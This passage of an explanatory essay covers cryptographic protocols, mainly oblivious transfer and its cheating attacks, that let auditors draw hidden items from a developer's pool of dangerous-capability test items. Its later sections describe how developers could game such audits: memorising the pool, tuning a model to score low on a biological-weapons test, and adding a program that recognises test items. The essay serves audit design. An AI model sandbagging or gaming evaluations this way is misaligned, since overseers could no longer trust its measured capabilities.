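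The keys don't depend on the auditor's requests, so the developer can lock the pool and send it days before the audit. Answering the 200 requests then takes about 18 milliseconds.

Items of 20 kilobytes are much longer than the output of an ordinary hash function, so the usual remedy is to use the hashed key as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches it to the length of the item. Padding the items to a common length protects only the developer, by hiding the length of each undrawn item from the auditor. Padding can greatly enlarge the pool when a few items are very long. If most items are 2 kilobytes and one is 200, padding turns a pool of 20 megabytes into one of 2 gigabytes. Shortening the long item or leaving it out would keep the pool smaller.

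Chu and Tzeng's first scheme illustrates the extra work needed to avoid random oracles. The auditor chooses a polynomial that is zero at the item numbers it wants and nowhere else in the pool. For items 2 and 4 this is (x − 2)(x − 4), which equals 3 at item 1 and −1 at item 3. The auditor masks the coefficients and sends them to the developer, who uses them to compute a public encryption key for each item without learning where the polynomial is zero. The auditor knows the matching secret key only for items where the polynomial is zero. A polynomial of degree k with leading coefficient 1 has at most k zeros, so the auditor can't have more than k secret keys.

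This protocol is elegant but slow, because the developer must compute (k + 2)n exponentiations. In the audit that is 2,020,000, which takes about three minutes at the speed above. The proof also covers only a semi-honest auditor. Chu and Tzeng know of no attack by a malicious auditor, but they can't rule out that oddly formed coefficients would reveal a combination of two items.

Khosravani, Eghlidos and Aref, in *Efficient Pairing-Free Adaptable k-out-of-N Oblivious Transfer Protocols*, offer three newer schemes that don't use random oracles. These need about as many messages and exponentiations as Chu and Tzeng's second scheme. Their Python programs transferred 7 items out of 45 in 0.8 to 1.2 seconds on a desktop computer. The audit would take two or three minutes at the speed of the scheme closest to Chu and Tzeng's. Their proofs assume that both sides are semi-honest, and they show only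 that the auditor can't recover an undrawn item in full, not that it learns nothing about the item. Half of a dangerous biology question may be harmful enough.

### Building the draw from simple transfers

Naor and Pinkas instead start with 1-out-of-2 transfers. Suppose a pool has four items, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. The developer creates two keys for the first digit, P₀ and P₁, and two for the second, Q₀ and Q₁. It encrypts each item with the two keys that match its digits, so item 10 gets P₁ and Q₀. The auditor then takes one key from each pair by oblivious transfer. If it takes P₁ and Q₀, it can open item 10 but lacks at least one key for every other item.

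The developer must not combine the keys directly with the items by exclusive-or. Each key is used for two of the four items, so an auditor who took the exclusive-or of all four encryptions would cancel every key and learn the exclusive-or of the four items. Naor and Pinkas prevent this by feeding the key and the item number into a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Items 10 and 11 then get different masks, although both use P₁. An ordinary cipher such as AES can serve as the pseudorandom function.

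For N items, the method needs log₂ N simple transfers, rounded up, which is 14 for a pool of 10,000. To draw 200 items, the auditor repeats the procedure 200 times, for a total of 2,800 simple transfers. Each draw needs new keys, because an auditor who used the same set to take items 00 and 11 from a pool of four would have all four keys and could open every item. In the full pool, two random items differ in about 7 of their 14 binary digits, so the keys to both would open about 128 items.

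With Chu and Tzeng's scheme, which takes six exponentiations per 1-out-of-2 transfer, the 2,800 transfers would be slower than drawing the 200 items directly. Transfer extension is faster because it runs only a small number of real transfers and uses hashing to produce thousands more from them. Ishai and colleagues compare it to encrypting a long message, where slow public-key encryption protects only a short key and a fast cipher encrypts the message itself.

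The construction starts by swapping the roles. The auditor writes its 2,800 choices as a column of zeros and ones and makes 128 random columns of the same length. For each random column, it offers the developer a choice between the column itself and its exclusive-or with the column of choices. The developer picks a secret string s of 128 random bits and uses one bit per column to choose which version to receive, in 128 ordinary oblivious transfers.

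Both sides then read their tables row by row. Where the auditor's choice is 0, the developer's row is the same as the auditor's. Where the choice is 1, the developer's row is the auditor's row ⊕ s. For each of the 2,800 pairs of keys, the developer masks the first key with a hash of its own row and the second with a hash of its row ⊕ s. The auditor can then unmask the key it chose by hashing its own row. To unmask the other key, it would need s, which the 128 transfers hid from it.

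| Method of drawing 200 items from 10,000 | Exponentiations by both sides | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and Tzeng, second scheme | 10,601 | 0.96 seconds |
| Chu and Tzeng, first scheme | 2,020,602 | 3 minutes |
| 2,800 simple transfers | 16,800 | 1.5 seconds |
| 2,800 simple transfers by extension | 768 | 0.07 seconds |

The times leave out hashing and encryption, and the last two methods need much more of both. Their basic versions also encrypt the whole pool 200 times, though the developer can instead encrypt the items once and repeat the procedure only for 10,000 short keys, which adds 32 megabytes if each key is 16 bytes. Against a malicious auditor, the extension needs spot checks that multiply the work involved. In a single audit, saving less than a second isn't worth this trouble. Extension is valuable in general secure computation, which needs at least one transfer for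 every bit of a party's input.

### What a future quantum computer could recover

A quantum computer able to compute discrete logarithms could open the whole pool by computing just one. It would find x from g and y, then raise each of the 10,000 public hashes to the power x to get every key. In the toy case, anyone who notices that 13 is 2⁷ can fill in the key column of the table the same way. The auditor could run the quantum attack on its saved messages, and so could an outsider who had recorded the traffic. Sending everything over a connection with quantum-resistant encryption would stop the outsider but not the auditor.

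The same computer would not help a developer learn what the auditor drew, because every item has a mask that would produce the same request.

Transfer extension reverses this if Chu and Tzeng's scheme supplies the 128 base transfers. The developer is then the chooser in those transfers, so its string s is unconditionally protected. The masks on the undrawn keys rely on hashing, so computing discrete logarithms wouldn't help the auditor remove them. The auditor's columns have only computational protection. If the developer later recovered both versions of a single column, it could exclusive-or them to get the complete list of the auditor's choices. This arrangement suits a pool of dangerous items better, which gives an audit a reason besides speed to use extension.

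A developer could also hedge by splitting every item into two random-looking parts whose exclusive-or is the item, then sending one part with Chu and Tzeng's scheme and the other with a quantum-resistant protocol. An auditor would have to break both to read an undrawn item. But the draw would be only as secret as the weaker protocol keeps it, since both sets of requests depend on the same 200 numbers. Khosravani and colleagues, whose own schemes a quantum computer would break, suggest such hybrids for future work.

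### Quantum-resistant replacements

The part of Chu and Tzeng's scheme that needs replacing is an oblivious pseudorandom function. One side holds a secret key, the other holds an input, and together they compute a random-looking value that only the second side learns. Here the key is x, the input is the item number, and the value unlocks the item. Davidson and colleagues specify this type of function for elliptic curves, along with an optional proof that the key holder used the same key throughout, which matters if the developer might cheat. A quantum-resistant version could replace the function in Chu and Tzeng's scheme, and the developer would still lock each item with the function's value for that item's number.

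*Pool* (Davidson, Deo and Tremblay Thibault, 2025) gives the fastest such function considered here. It is based on learning with rounding, the problem of recovering a secret from products that have lost their last digits. After preparations that don't depend on the input, one evaluation takes less than 2 milliseconds and 11.9 kilobytes of communication. Two hundred would take under half a second and 2.4 megabytes, which is small compared with the pool of test items. But those figures are for semi-honest parties, so the developer would have no proven protection from an auditor who breaks the protocol's rules.

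*The 2Hash OPRF Framework* (Beullens, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025) includes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party show that a statement is true without revealing why. Its function takes 0.57 seconds and just under a megabyte of data per item. For 200 items, that is about two minutes and almost as much data as the pool itself, which an audit could still easily handle. Yang, Benhamouda and colleagues propose another candidate in *Gold OPRF*, which adds the key to the input and raises the sum to a fixed public power modulo a prime.

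Libert, Ling and colleagues had earlier built the complete adaptive k-out-of-n protocol from lattice problems in *Adaptive Oblivious Transfer with Access Control from Lattice Assumptions*, with protection against malicious parties on both sides. The developer encrypts the pool once. For each item it wants, the auditor adds a random mask to the encrypted item's contents and scrambles the result so that the developer can't recognise it. The developer decrypts this and returns the masked item. The auditor must also prove that it started from an item in the pool, since otherwise it could have the developer decrypt something else.

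Other researchers are trying to make simple transfers easier to prepare. In their protocols, the two sides exchange keys once, and then each computes its half of as many random transfers as it needs without further messages. They later adjust these transfers to match the auditor's real choices. According to *Post-Quantum Public-Key Pseudorandom Correlation Functions for OT* (Agrawal, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026), the fastest protocols of this kind that are not quantum-resistant now manage about 30,000 transfers a second. The paper's lattice version manages a few hundred. At that rate, the 2,800 transfers in Naor and Pinkas's method would take about ten seconds, but the public keys run to a few hundred megabytes, which is more than the pool.

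*Compressed Post-Quantum Silent OT from Isogenies* (Fallahpour, Herlédan Le Merdy and Riahinia, 2026) reduces the keys to about 100 kilobytes by using isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Its estimated rate is 7 single-bit transfers a second. Supplying the 128 base transfers for an extension, with 128-bit keys, would take 16,384 of these single-bit transfers, or about 39 minutes.

Work on quantum links also continues, in *A Practical Protocol for Quantum Oblivious Transfer from One-Way Functions* (2024) and *Improving Quantum Oblivious Transfer using Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026). The lattice-based functions are more realistic for a developer and an auditor with ordinary computers. Two of them have published timings, and even the slower one would add only minutes to an audit.

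## Cheating during the transfer, by either side

A developer that wants a better score can cheat before the auditor requests any items. It can fill the pool with easy items, enter the same item several times, or swap out the items it described to the auditor. Oblivious transfer prevents none of this, and drawing more items doesn't solve the problem by itself. If all 10,000 items are easy, the auditor sees only easy items whether it draws 200 or 5,000, and it can't tell that the developer kept a harder pool for its own use.

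### Fixing the pool in advance

The auditor needs a description of what the pool should contain and a commitment to the pool made before the audit. Chu and Tzeng's second scheme provides the commitment with little extra work. Before the audit, the developer encrypts the pool and publishes a hash of y and the encrypted items. Since y determines the secret x, and x determines every key, each encrypted item can be decrypted in only one way. If the developer later changes an item, the encrypted pool no longer matches the hash. The developer should publish only the hash and send the encrypted pool to auditors, so that outsiders can't store the pool and decrypt it with a future quantum computer.

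Green and Hohenberger (2008), in *Universally Composable Adaptive Oblivious Transfer*, distinguish protocols by who makes the encryption keys. If the chooser makes them, as in Chu and Tzeng's polynomial scheme, the sender has to encrypt the whole pool again for each chooser. It could then change items between transfers or show different auditors different versions. If the sender instead encrypts the pool once under its own keys and then helps open single items, every auditor can work from the same encrypted pool. Two auditors can confirm that they have the same pool by comparing hashes of it, without telling each other which items they drew.

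If the developer has already committed to the pool, for example when it published its own results on those items, it has to show that the encrypted items match that commitment. It can do this with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each item together with a random string, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. An item's place in the tree can be confirmed from its random string and one neighbouring hash at each level, which for 10,000 items means 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The developer encrypts the random string and these hashes along with the item, and the auditor recomputes the root for every item it opens. *Authenticated private information retrieval* (Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues, 2023) warns that authentication tags attached to items must also identify each item's position and the version of the database. Otherwise the server could swap or duplicate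 entries, or restore an old version, undetected.

This check covers only the 200 drawn items. A zero-knowledge proof could also cover the other 9,800, but it would take a lot of computation because it would have to reproduce the hashing of the whole 200-megabyte pool. Checking only the drawn items creates a new danger, since an auditor who reports a mismatch reveals something about which items it drew.

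### How a spoiled item exposes the draw

Suppose the developer encrypts item 17 with the wrong key and treats the other 9,999 items correctly. An auditor who didn't draw item 17 notices nothing, but one who did gets gibberish. If the auditor asks for a replacement, the developer learns that item 17 is in the draw. If the developer can count on a complaint, it can also infer from silence that item 17 isn't in the draw. This is a selective-failure attack. Dietz and Tessaro (2024), in *Fully Malicious Authenticated PIR*, credit Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky with noticing it in private information retrieval, where adding a Merkle tree to the database makes the attack possible.

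As Colombo and colleagues point out, a server can learn of a failure from what the client does next, even if the client doesn't complain openly. For example, an auditor who reports a score out of 199 instead of 200 reveals to the developer that one item failed.

Spoiling a single item reveals little about the draw, because the auditor has only a 1/50 chance of holding that item. The attack is much stronger if the developer can decide at each transfer which items to spoil. Suppose the auditor fetches items one at a time, each from a freshly encrypted pool. The developer spoils half the pool and sees whether the transfer fails. If the auditor keeps requesting the same item, the developer can halve the remaining candidates each time and identify the item within 14 rounds.

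In *Simulatable Adaptive Oblivious Transfer*, Camenisch, Neven and shelat (2007) reject the argument that such behaviour would be bad for business. They give the example of a failing patent database that could make more money by selling a company's recent searches to competitors than by continuing its service.

Naor and Pinkas's definition of security doesn't rule this attack out. Camenisch and colleagues call the definition half-simulation, because it compares only what the auditor learns with the exchange through the trusted third party Charlie. It tests the auditor's privacy only against what the developer sees during the protocol, which doesn't include what the auditor ends up with. When item 17 is spoiled, the developer sees the same kind of messages whether or not the auditor draws it, so the protocol meets the definition even though the auditor's next email may give the draw away.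 Naor and Pinkas's own adaptive protocols have this weakness. The two recognised the problem in 1999 and remarked, without proof, that it could be fixed.

Full simulation compares the real protocol with one in which both sides deal with Charlie, and it considers the two sides' outputs together. Before each transfer, Charlie asks the developer whether it should succeed, and the developer answers yes or no without learning the auditor's choice. The real protocol is secure if, for every cheating developer, some developer dealing with Charlie could produce an indistinguishable pair of outputs. The auditor's output is the list of items it received, so the comparison now includes failed transfers.

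Suppose a developer could make the first transfer fail only for item 1 and the second only for item 2. An auditor who asked for item 1 and then item 2 would get neither, while one who asked for them in the opposite order would get both. A developer dealing with Charlie couldn't produce this pattern, because its answers can't depend on the auditor's choices, which it doesn't know. A protocol that allows the pattern therefore fails the definition.

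### Oblivious transfer from blind signatures

Camenisch and colleagues achieve full simulation with blind signatures. A blind signature is a digital signature that the signer makes without seeing the message. The requester disguises the message, the signer signs the disguised version, and the requester removes the disguise, leaving an ordinary signature that anyone can check with the signer's public key. The construction needs signatures that are unique, meaning each message has at most one valid signature.

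1. The developer creates a secret key and a public key, and signs every item number i to get sᵢ.
2. It encrypts each item as cᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ H(i, sᵢ), where H is a hash function, and sends the auditor the public key and all the encrypted items.
3. For each item it wants, the auditor obtains a blind signature on the item's number.
4. The auditor checks the signature. If it is valid, the auditor uses it to recover the item. If not, the auditor records a failure.

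The signatures serve as the keys to the items. An auditor can't get a 201st key because blind signatures have one-more unforgeability, which means nobody can produce more valid signatures than there were signing sessions. Each item number has only one valid signature, which protects the auditor. If there were two, the developer could encrypt the item with one and hand out the other, which would pass the check in step 4 but decrypt the item to gibberish.

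The developer might still try to make signing fail only for certain numbers. To prevent this, Camenisch and colleagues require selective-failure blindness, which they define with a game. A cheating signer chooses a public key and two messages, then takes part in two signing sessions without knowing which message is used in which session. Afterwards it learns which sessions failed, or sees both signatures if neither did. It must not be able to match messages to sessions noticeably better than by guessing. In older definitions, the signer learned only that at least one session had failed.

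Camenisch and colleagues illustrate the difference with an election in which an official signs ballots blindly. Under the older definitions, the official might be able to make the signing fail on ballots for John Kerry and succeed on ballots for George W. Bush. The Kerry voters could complain only by revealing how they voted.

The proof of the auditor's privacy constructs a new developer that deals with Charlie and runs the cheating developer as a subroutine. In every transfer, the new developer plays an auditor who wants item 1. If the cheating developer supplies a valid signature, the new developer tells Charlie to let the real transfer succeed, and otherwise to let it fail. This works without knowing which item the real auditor wants, because selective-failure blindness ensures that the chance of failure is practically the same for every item.

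Chu and Tzeng's second scheme is closely related to this construction. Its keys wᵢˣ are signatures of a kind Boldyreva proposed in 2003, so in the toy example the 8 that opens item 2 is also the developer's signature on the number 2. The version described earlier lacks only the check in step 4. On some elliptic curves, anyone can make that check with a pairing, a function that checks whether two exponents are equal without computing them. P-256 has no practical pairing, so on that curve the developer can instead attach the same-key proof that Davidson and colleagues specify.

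Camenisch and colleagues also found that, in Chu and Tzeng's scheme, the developer could learn about the auditor's choices by choosing a group whose order isn't prime. For example, the numbers from 1 to 22, multiplied modulo 23, form a group of order 22, but only half of them are powers of 2. Suppose the hash function can produce any of the 22 numbers and an item hashes to 5, which isn't a power of 2. With a mask of 3, the request is 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 17 modulo 23 and isn't a power of 2 either. No mask can change this, so the developer can tell from each request which half of the pool the item comes from. The auditor can avoid the flaw by checking that the group has prime order and that g generates all of it, or by insisting on a standard curve such as P-256, which has prime order.

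A second protocol by Camenisch and colleagues avoids random oracles. The auditor must prove that each request is for a single item in the pool, since a malformed request might otherwise yield the product of two items. The developer must also prove that it computed each answer correctly. The proofs stay short however large the pool is, because the developer signs all the permitted requests in advance and the auditor only has to show that it holds one of those signatures.

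These security proofs rewind the cheating party to an earlier point and run it again, which doesn't work if several transfers overlap. A developer that serves several auditors at once may therefore prefer the protocol by Green and Hohenberger, which remains secure when many copies run together. It needs a string of public parameters that someone has generated honestly. The protocol would add about 12 megabytes to the audit's 200-megabyte pool, assuming typical sizes for the group elements.

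### Complaining without revealing the draw

Under full simulation, the developer can still commit to gibberish as item 17. Charlie would deliver it, and an auditor who complained would still reveal that it had drawn that item. The improvement is that the developer has to choose which items to spoil before the first transfer and can't change its choice during the audit. How much the developer learns from the spoiled items depends on how the auditor complains.

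The best protection is to delay all complaints until the model has answered the test. The auditor notes that item 17 is bad and continues as if nothing had happened. By the time it complains, the developer can no longer tune the model for this audit. The auditor does lose some secrecy if it reuses the same draw for the next model.

The auditor must also decide how to score spoiled items. If it leaves them out, the developer can raise its model's score by spoiling items that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model can solve 6,000 of the 10,000 items, and the developer spoils 1,000 of the other 4,000. An average draw of 200 items has 120 that the model solves, 60 that it misses and 20 that are spoiled. Leaving out the spoiled items raises the score from 60% to 67%. If the auditor counts them as wrong answers, the score stays at 60%.

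This rule is fair only if an honest developer never appears to have spoiled an item. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) makes this a general requirement for protocols that detect cheating. If honest parties could trigger an accusation, a cheater could always blame a malfunction. In the audit, the published hash of the encrypted pool prevents most disputes. Before opening anything, the auditor checks the file it received against this hash. If they don't match, the auditor asks for the whole file again, which reveals nothing about its draw. Any item still unreadable after that was bad when the developer committed to it.

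Reporting only the number of bad items also helps hide the auditor's choices, but not always. Suppose the developer has spoiled 50 items, and a random draw of 200 contains one of them on average. If the auditor reports one bad item, each of the 50 still has a 1 in 50 chance of being in the draw. If the auditor reports two, the chance rises to 1 in 25. But if the developer spoiled only item 17, a report of one bad item reveals that item 17 was in the draw. The auditor could agree to report only totals above five, for example, so that whether it complained usually wouldn't depend on any single item.

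An auditor could also invent a complaint, so the public may want evidence. With the blind-signature construction, the auditor can publish the signature it received on the number 17. Anyone can check that the signature is valid and that decrypting the published encryption of item 17 with it produces gibberish. The auditor can't fake this evidence, because it can't forge the signature or choose what the signature decrypts to. However, the evidence reveals which item the auditor chose, so the auditor should also wait until after the test to publish it.

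*Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) gives a protocol for secure computation in which a party that catches the other cheating gets a certificate that convinces outsiders without revealing anything about its own input. Nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent party. An auditor with such a certificate could complain at once without naming the item. But the developer might still learn the item from the timing, since a certificate that appears only when the auditor has drawn item 17 reveals as much as a complaint about item 17.

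### Random checks the developer can't predict

A random draw is also an inspection of the pool. If m of the n items are bad, C(n−m, k) of the C(n, k) possible draws contain none of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance of drawing at least one bad item is therefore

1 − C(n−m, k) / C(n, k).

If 50 of 1,000 items are bad, a random draw of 60 contains at least one bad item about 96% of the time. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese and colleagues, uses the same calculation to check whether a storage company still has a customer's files. For k items drawn from n, of which m are bad, the paper gives a lower bound of 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ and an upper bound of 1 − (1 − m/(n−k+1))ᵏ, which here are 95.4% and 96.2%.

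The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every bad item it draws. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a wrong reference answer or an item much easier than the developer promised is harder to spot. If the auditor recognises only half of the bad items it draws, the chance of catching the developer in this example falls to about 79%. An auditor might therefore draw 260 items instead of 200 and pay experts to examine 60 of them closely. The developer can't prepare those 60 specially, because it doesn't know which ones they are.

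Random checks rarely find a small number of bad items. Ateniese and colleagues deal with this by storing files redundantly so that the owner can repair minor damage. Test items can't be reconstructed from one another, but a few bad ones have little effect on the score. The table shows this for a draw of 200 from the pool of 10,000. The last column assumes that the developer replaced items its model would certainly miss with items it would certainly solve.

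| Bad items in the pool | Chance that the draw contains one or more | Most they can add to the expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 10 | 18% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 100 | 87% | 1 percentage point |
| 500 | 99.997% | 5 percentage points |

Random checks therefore protect the score better than they protect the secrecy of the auditor's choice, because the sender can try to find out whether the auditor holds a particular item by spoiling that item alone.

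In cut-and-choose protocols, one party prepares many copies of something and the other opens and inspects a random selection. Lindell and Pinkas (2011), in *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer*, apply this to garbled circuits, which are encrypted programs that the recipient can run without seeing the sender's input. The sender prepares s circuits. The recipient opens half of them, runs the rest, and accepts the majority result. To change that result, the sender would have to corrupt at least a quarter of all the circuits without the recipient opening any of the corrupted ones. The chance of this is about 2^(−0.311s), or about one in a trillion with 128 circuits.

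In an earlier version of the protocol, the sender delivered the keys to the inspected circuits separately from the keys to the circuits in use, so it could supply good keys for inspection and bad ones for use. Lindell and Pinkas prevented this with cut-and-choose oblivious transfer, which delivers both kinds together. The recipient gets both keys from each pair for the circuits it will inspect and one key from each pair for the others, and the sender can't tell which circuits are which. An auditor should likewise receive its inspection items and test items in a single transfer. If it asked the developer to open 60 numbered items for inspection and drew its test items separately, the developer would know which items had to pass inspection.

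In Lindell and Pinkas's protocol, the recipient sometimes sees circuits disagree and knows that the sender has cheated, but it must still accept the majority result and say nothing. The sender might have built a circuit that fails only when the first bit of the recipient's input is 1, in which case stopping the protocol would reveal that bit.

*Founding Cryptography on Oblivious Transfer* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2008) uses a different kind of hidden check, called a watchlist. Two parties jointly simulate many servers that carry out a computation for them. Each party secretly picks some servers to watch and can see everything that happens inside them. The computation tolerates a limited number of faulty servers, so a cheater has to corrupt many to gain anything, and is then almost certain to corrupt one that the other party is watching.

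The parties set up the watchlists with oblivious transfer. Each party offers the other a random string for every server, and the other receives only some of the strings. The parties then use the strings to encrypt reports on what each server is doing, so each party can read the reports only for the servers it watches. Watchlists are more efficient than cut-and-choose, which discards every copy the recipient opens and has the remaining copies all repeat the same work, because the unwatched servers do different parts of a useful computation.

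A developer could keep similar reports on its test items. Each report would record who wrote the item, who checked the answer, and when the item entered the pool. The developer would encrypt the report with the item's own key, so an auditor who drew the item could also read its history. The developer would have to keep honest records for all 10,000 items, even though the auditor would read only 200.

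Dietz and Tessaro's private retrieval protocol hides checks among the client's requests. Some queries ask for the sum of a random selection of database entries, and the server can't tell them from ordinary queries. If the server has committed to a malformed database, each check has about an even chance of exposing it, so a server that could break the client's privacy has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 checks. If many clients use the same database and can complain publicly, one check per client may be enough, since about half of the checks would fail.

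Hidden checks work partly by deterrence. Aumann and Lindell formalise this with the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. A protocol has a deterrence factor ε if it exposes any successful cheating with a probability of at least ε. In their simplest protocol, the recipient inspects one of two garbled circuits, so ε is 1/2. With ten circuits, ε is 9/10. If ε is 96%, as in the pool of 1,000 items, cheating is worthwhile on average only if the gain from success is more than 24 times the loss from exposure. If ε is 2%, as with one spoiled item in 10,000, cheating is worthwhile on average unless the loss from exposure is at least 49 times the gain from success.

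### Auditors who want more than their share

An auditor can't get more than 200 items from 200 requests, but it might try to make more requests. Green and Hohenberger's protocol doesn't enforce a limit, so the developer has to stop answering after the 200th request. An auditor that returns under another name could therefore get 200 more items. The developer can require each auditor to sign its requests with a registered key, but this works only if someone checks who is behind each registration.

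A more reliable safeguard is to limit the total number of requests for the pool. One-more unforgeability applies to all auditors together, so if the developer answers 2,000 requests, the auditors can open at most 2,000 items between them, even if they use multiple names or work together. The developer can enforce this limit alone by counting requests.

Without a limit on the total number of items drawn, auditors can reconstruct the pool by sharing their draws. Fifty auditors drawing at random would get only about 64% of it, but they could get all of it by agreeing in advance which item numbers each would take. The developer couldn't detect the agreement, because hiding each auditor's selection also hides any pattern among the selections.

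The developer could instead divide its 10,000 items into ten pools of 1,000 and give each auditor access to only one. Auditors who share a pool could then expose at most a tenth of the items. But drawing 200 items from 1,000 multiplies the work of tuning by only 5, compared with 50 for the undivided pool. Smaller pools therefore limit how many items auditors can expose, but make it easier for the developer to tune for the test.

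Oblivious transfer also makes leaks harder to trace. If item 17 appears on the internet, the developer doesn't know which auditors had it. The developer could word every item slightly differently for each auditor, so that a leaked copy would identify its source. But the auditors would then have different pools and could no longer check them against a single published hash. A developer more worried about dangerous items leaking than about keeping the draw secret might do better to work with a few auditors it can hold to a contract.

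## Tuning to the whole pool instead of the draw

Even if both sides follow the protocol exactly, the developer has read all 10,000 items and can tune its model to every one. The argument that a hidden draw discourages tuning therefore assumes that tuning to all 10,000 would take too much work. It also assumes that the developer wants a high score and can't tell which 200 items will count. Under these assumptions, the developer could raise its score only by improving the ability that the items test.

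Developers sometimes want a low score. If the pool measures how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a low score may allow an earlier release, so the developer might tune the model to fail. This hardly affects the argument, because the developer still has to either know which items count or tune to all of them. Oblivious transfer hides which items count, at least until the auditor gives them to the model. The assumption that tuning to the whole pool takes too much effort is much weaker, since the developer already has every question and answer.

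### What partial tuning gains

Suppose a model answers a share p of the pool correctly without tuning. The developer picks m of the n items at random and tunes the model until it always gets them right. An item in the hidden draw is one of these with probability m/n, and otherwise the model answers it correctly with probability p. The expected score is therefore

m/n + (1 − m/n)p = p + (m/n)(1 − p).

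For a model that starts at 60%, this gives the following scores on 200 items drawn from 10,000. In the last column, the developer knows which items were drawn and tunes to those first.

| Items tuned | Expected score, hidden draw | Score, known draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 200 | 60.8% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 68% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The formula doesn't contain k, so drawing more items doesn't reduce what the developer can expect to gain on a hidden draw.

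A sensible developer would first run its model on the pool, then tune only to the items the model gets wrong. Tuning to each one adds 1/n to the expected score, so 200 items raise it to 62% and 4,000 raise it to 100%. The developer would probably stop earlier, because a perfect score would look suspicious. A believable 75% takes 1,500 items.

Whether tuning to the whole pool is worthwhile depends on the cost of correcting each item. Suppose each percentage point of the score is worth $20,000 to the developer. Correcting a missed item that it knows is in the draw adds half a point, worth $10,000. If the draw is hidden, correcting a missed item adds a hundredth of a point on average, worth $200. Hiding the draw therefore deters this developer only if correcting an item costs between $200 and $10,000. Below that range, the developer still gains by tuning to the whole pool, and above it, even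 a known test isn't worth tuning to.

Some items might fall in that range. A simulated cyberattack can take dozens of steps, and an engineer might spend a day or more getting a model through it. But the developer rarely has to work on items one at a time. It can train the model on all the worked solutions at once, and preparing the training run takes about as much work for 10,000 items as for 200.

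### How cheaply models absorb test items

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how many times a test has to appear in a model's training text before the model memorises the answers. They used MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million weights, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set into the training text. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, so no other contamination could affect the comparison.

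With up to about 10 copies of the test in their training text, the models scored little better than models trained without it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training text, or 28,000 tokens per problem. Even if training cost $100 per million tokens, memorising a problem would cost less than $3, far below the $200 at which a hidden draw starts to deter the developer in the example.

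The models had learned no mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to almost zero. The memorised solutions were also fragile. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell most on problems with long solutions, because one wrong token can derail the rest. An auditor who controls the temperature could raise it to check for memorisation. However, if the grader marks only the final answer, the developer can evade this check by training the model to give that answer without the solution.

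These models are tiny by current standards, and the threshold of 100 copies may not hold for larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests that memorising gets easier with size. They also found that training on more fresh text weakened the effect, so a developer who wants its model to memorise the pool can train on the pool last.

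Fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a small dataset, is the more likely method. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights whose makers publish its training data, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained the model on one half with worked answers from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. Each experiment took two to three hours on eight graphics processors.

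If an auditor drew items at random from a whole benchmark, about half would come from the half used for training, so the last column averages the scores on the two halves.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Half used for training | Other half | Expected on a hidden draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 45.9% |
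| MBPP (short Python programs) | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.9% |

The formula overstates what one short fine-tuning run achieves on the items it trains on, because the model did not recall them perfectly. It also leaves out any effect that tuning to one item has on the others, and on MuSR that effect was large. If the untuned half had stayed at 66%, the expected score on a hidden draw would have been 77%, but it was 88%, as high as if the developer had known the draw. The formula works better on MBPP, where little of the gain spread to the untuned half. The ZebraLogic figures are harder to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training data contained about half of that test.

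A gain that spreads to unseen items might be a real improvement. To check, Spiesberger and colleagues also tested each fine-tuned model on a related benchmark. Training on MuSR left scores on a set of detective puzzles at about 28%. They call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on one benchmark's kind of item but not on related tasks. The evidence is weak, because guessing would score about 24% on the detective puzzles. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised the score on another programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, so some of the MBPP gain was probably real.

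A developer can also tune to its pool by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, training examples that share a test item's task or logic but not its wording. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces problems they checked. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. When they added rewritten MuSR stories at that rate to the fine-tuning data of three models, scores on stories with no duplicates were 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning.

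A promise to keep the pool out of the training data would not prevent this if the developer relies on standard filters, which mostly look for matching text. None of the filters Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates. A developer who orders test items and practice problems from the same writers could easily end up with many such duplicates. Contamination of some kind is common. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and co-authors, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested.

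### Recognising items instead of learning them

A developer could get a perfect score without training the model. It could put a small program in front of the model that compares every incoming question with the 10,000 in the pool and returns the stored answer when it finds a match. The program would take about as long to write for 10,000 items as for 200, so hiding the draw would not add work for the developer. The program would work like Volkswagen's engine controls, and it is a simple way to build the model described in the lemma of Buchsbaum and colleagues.

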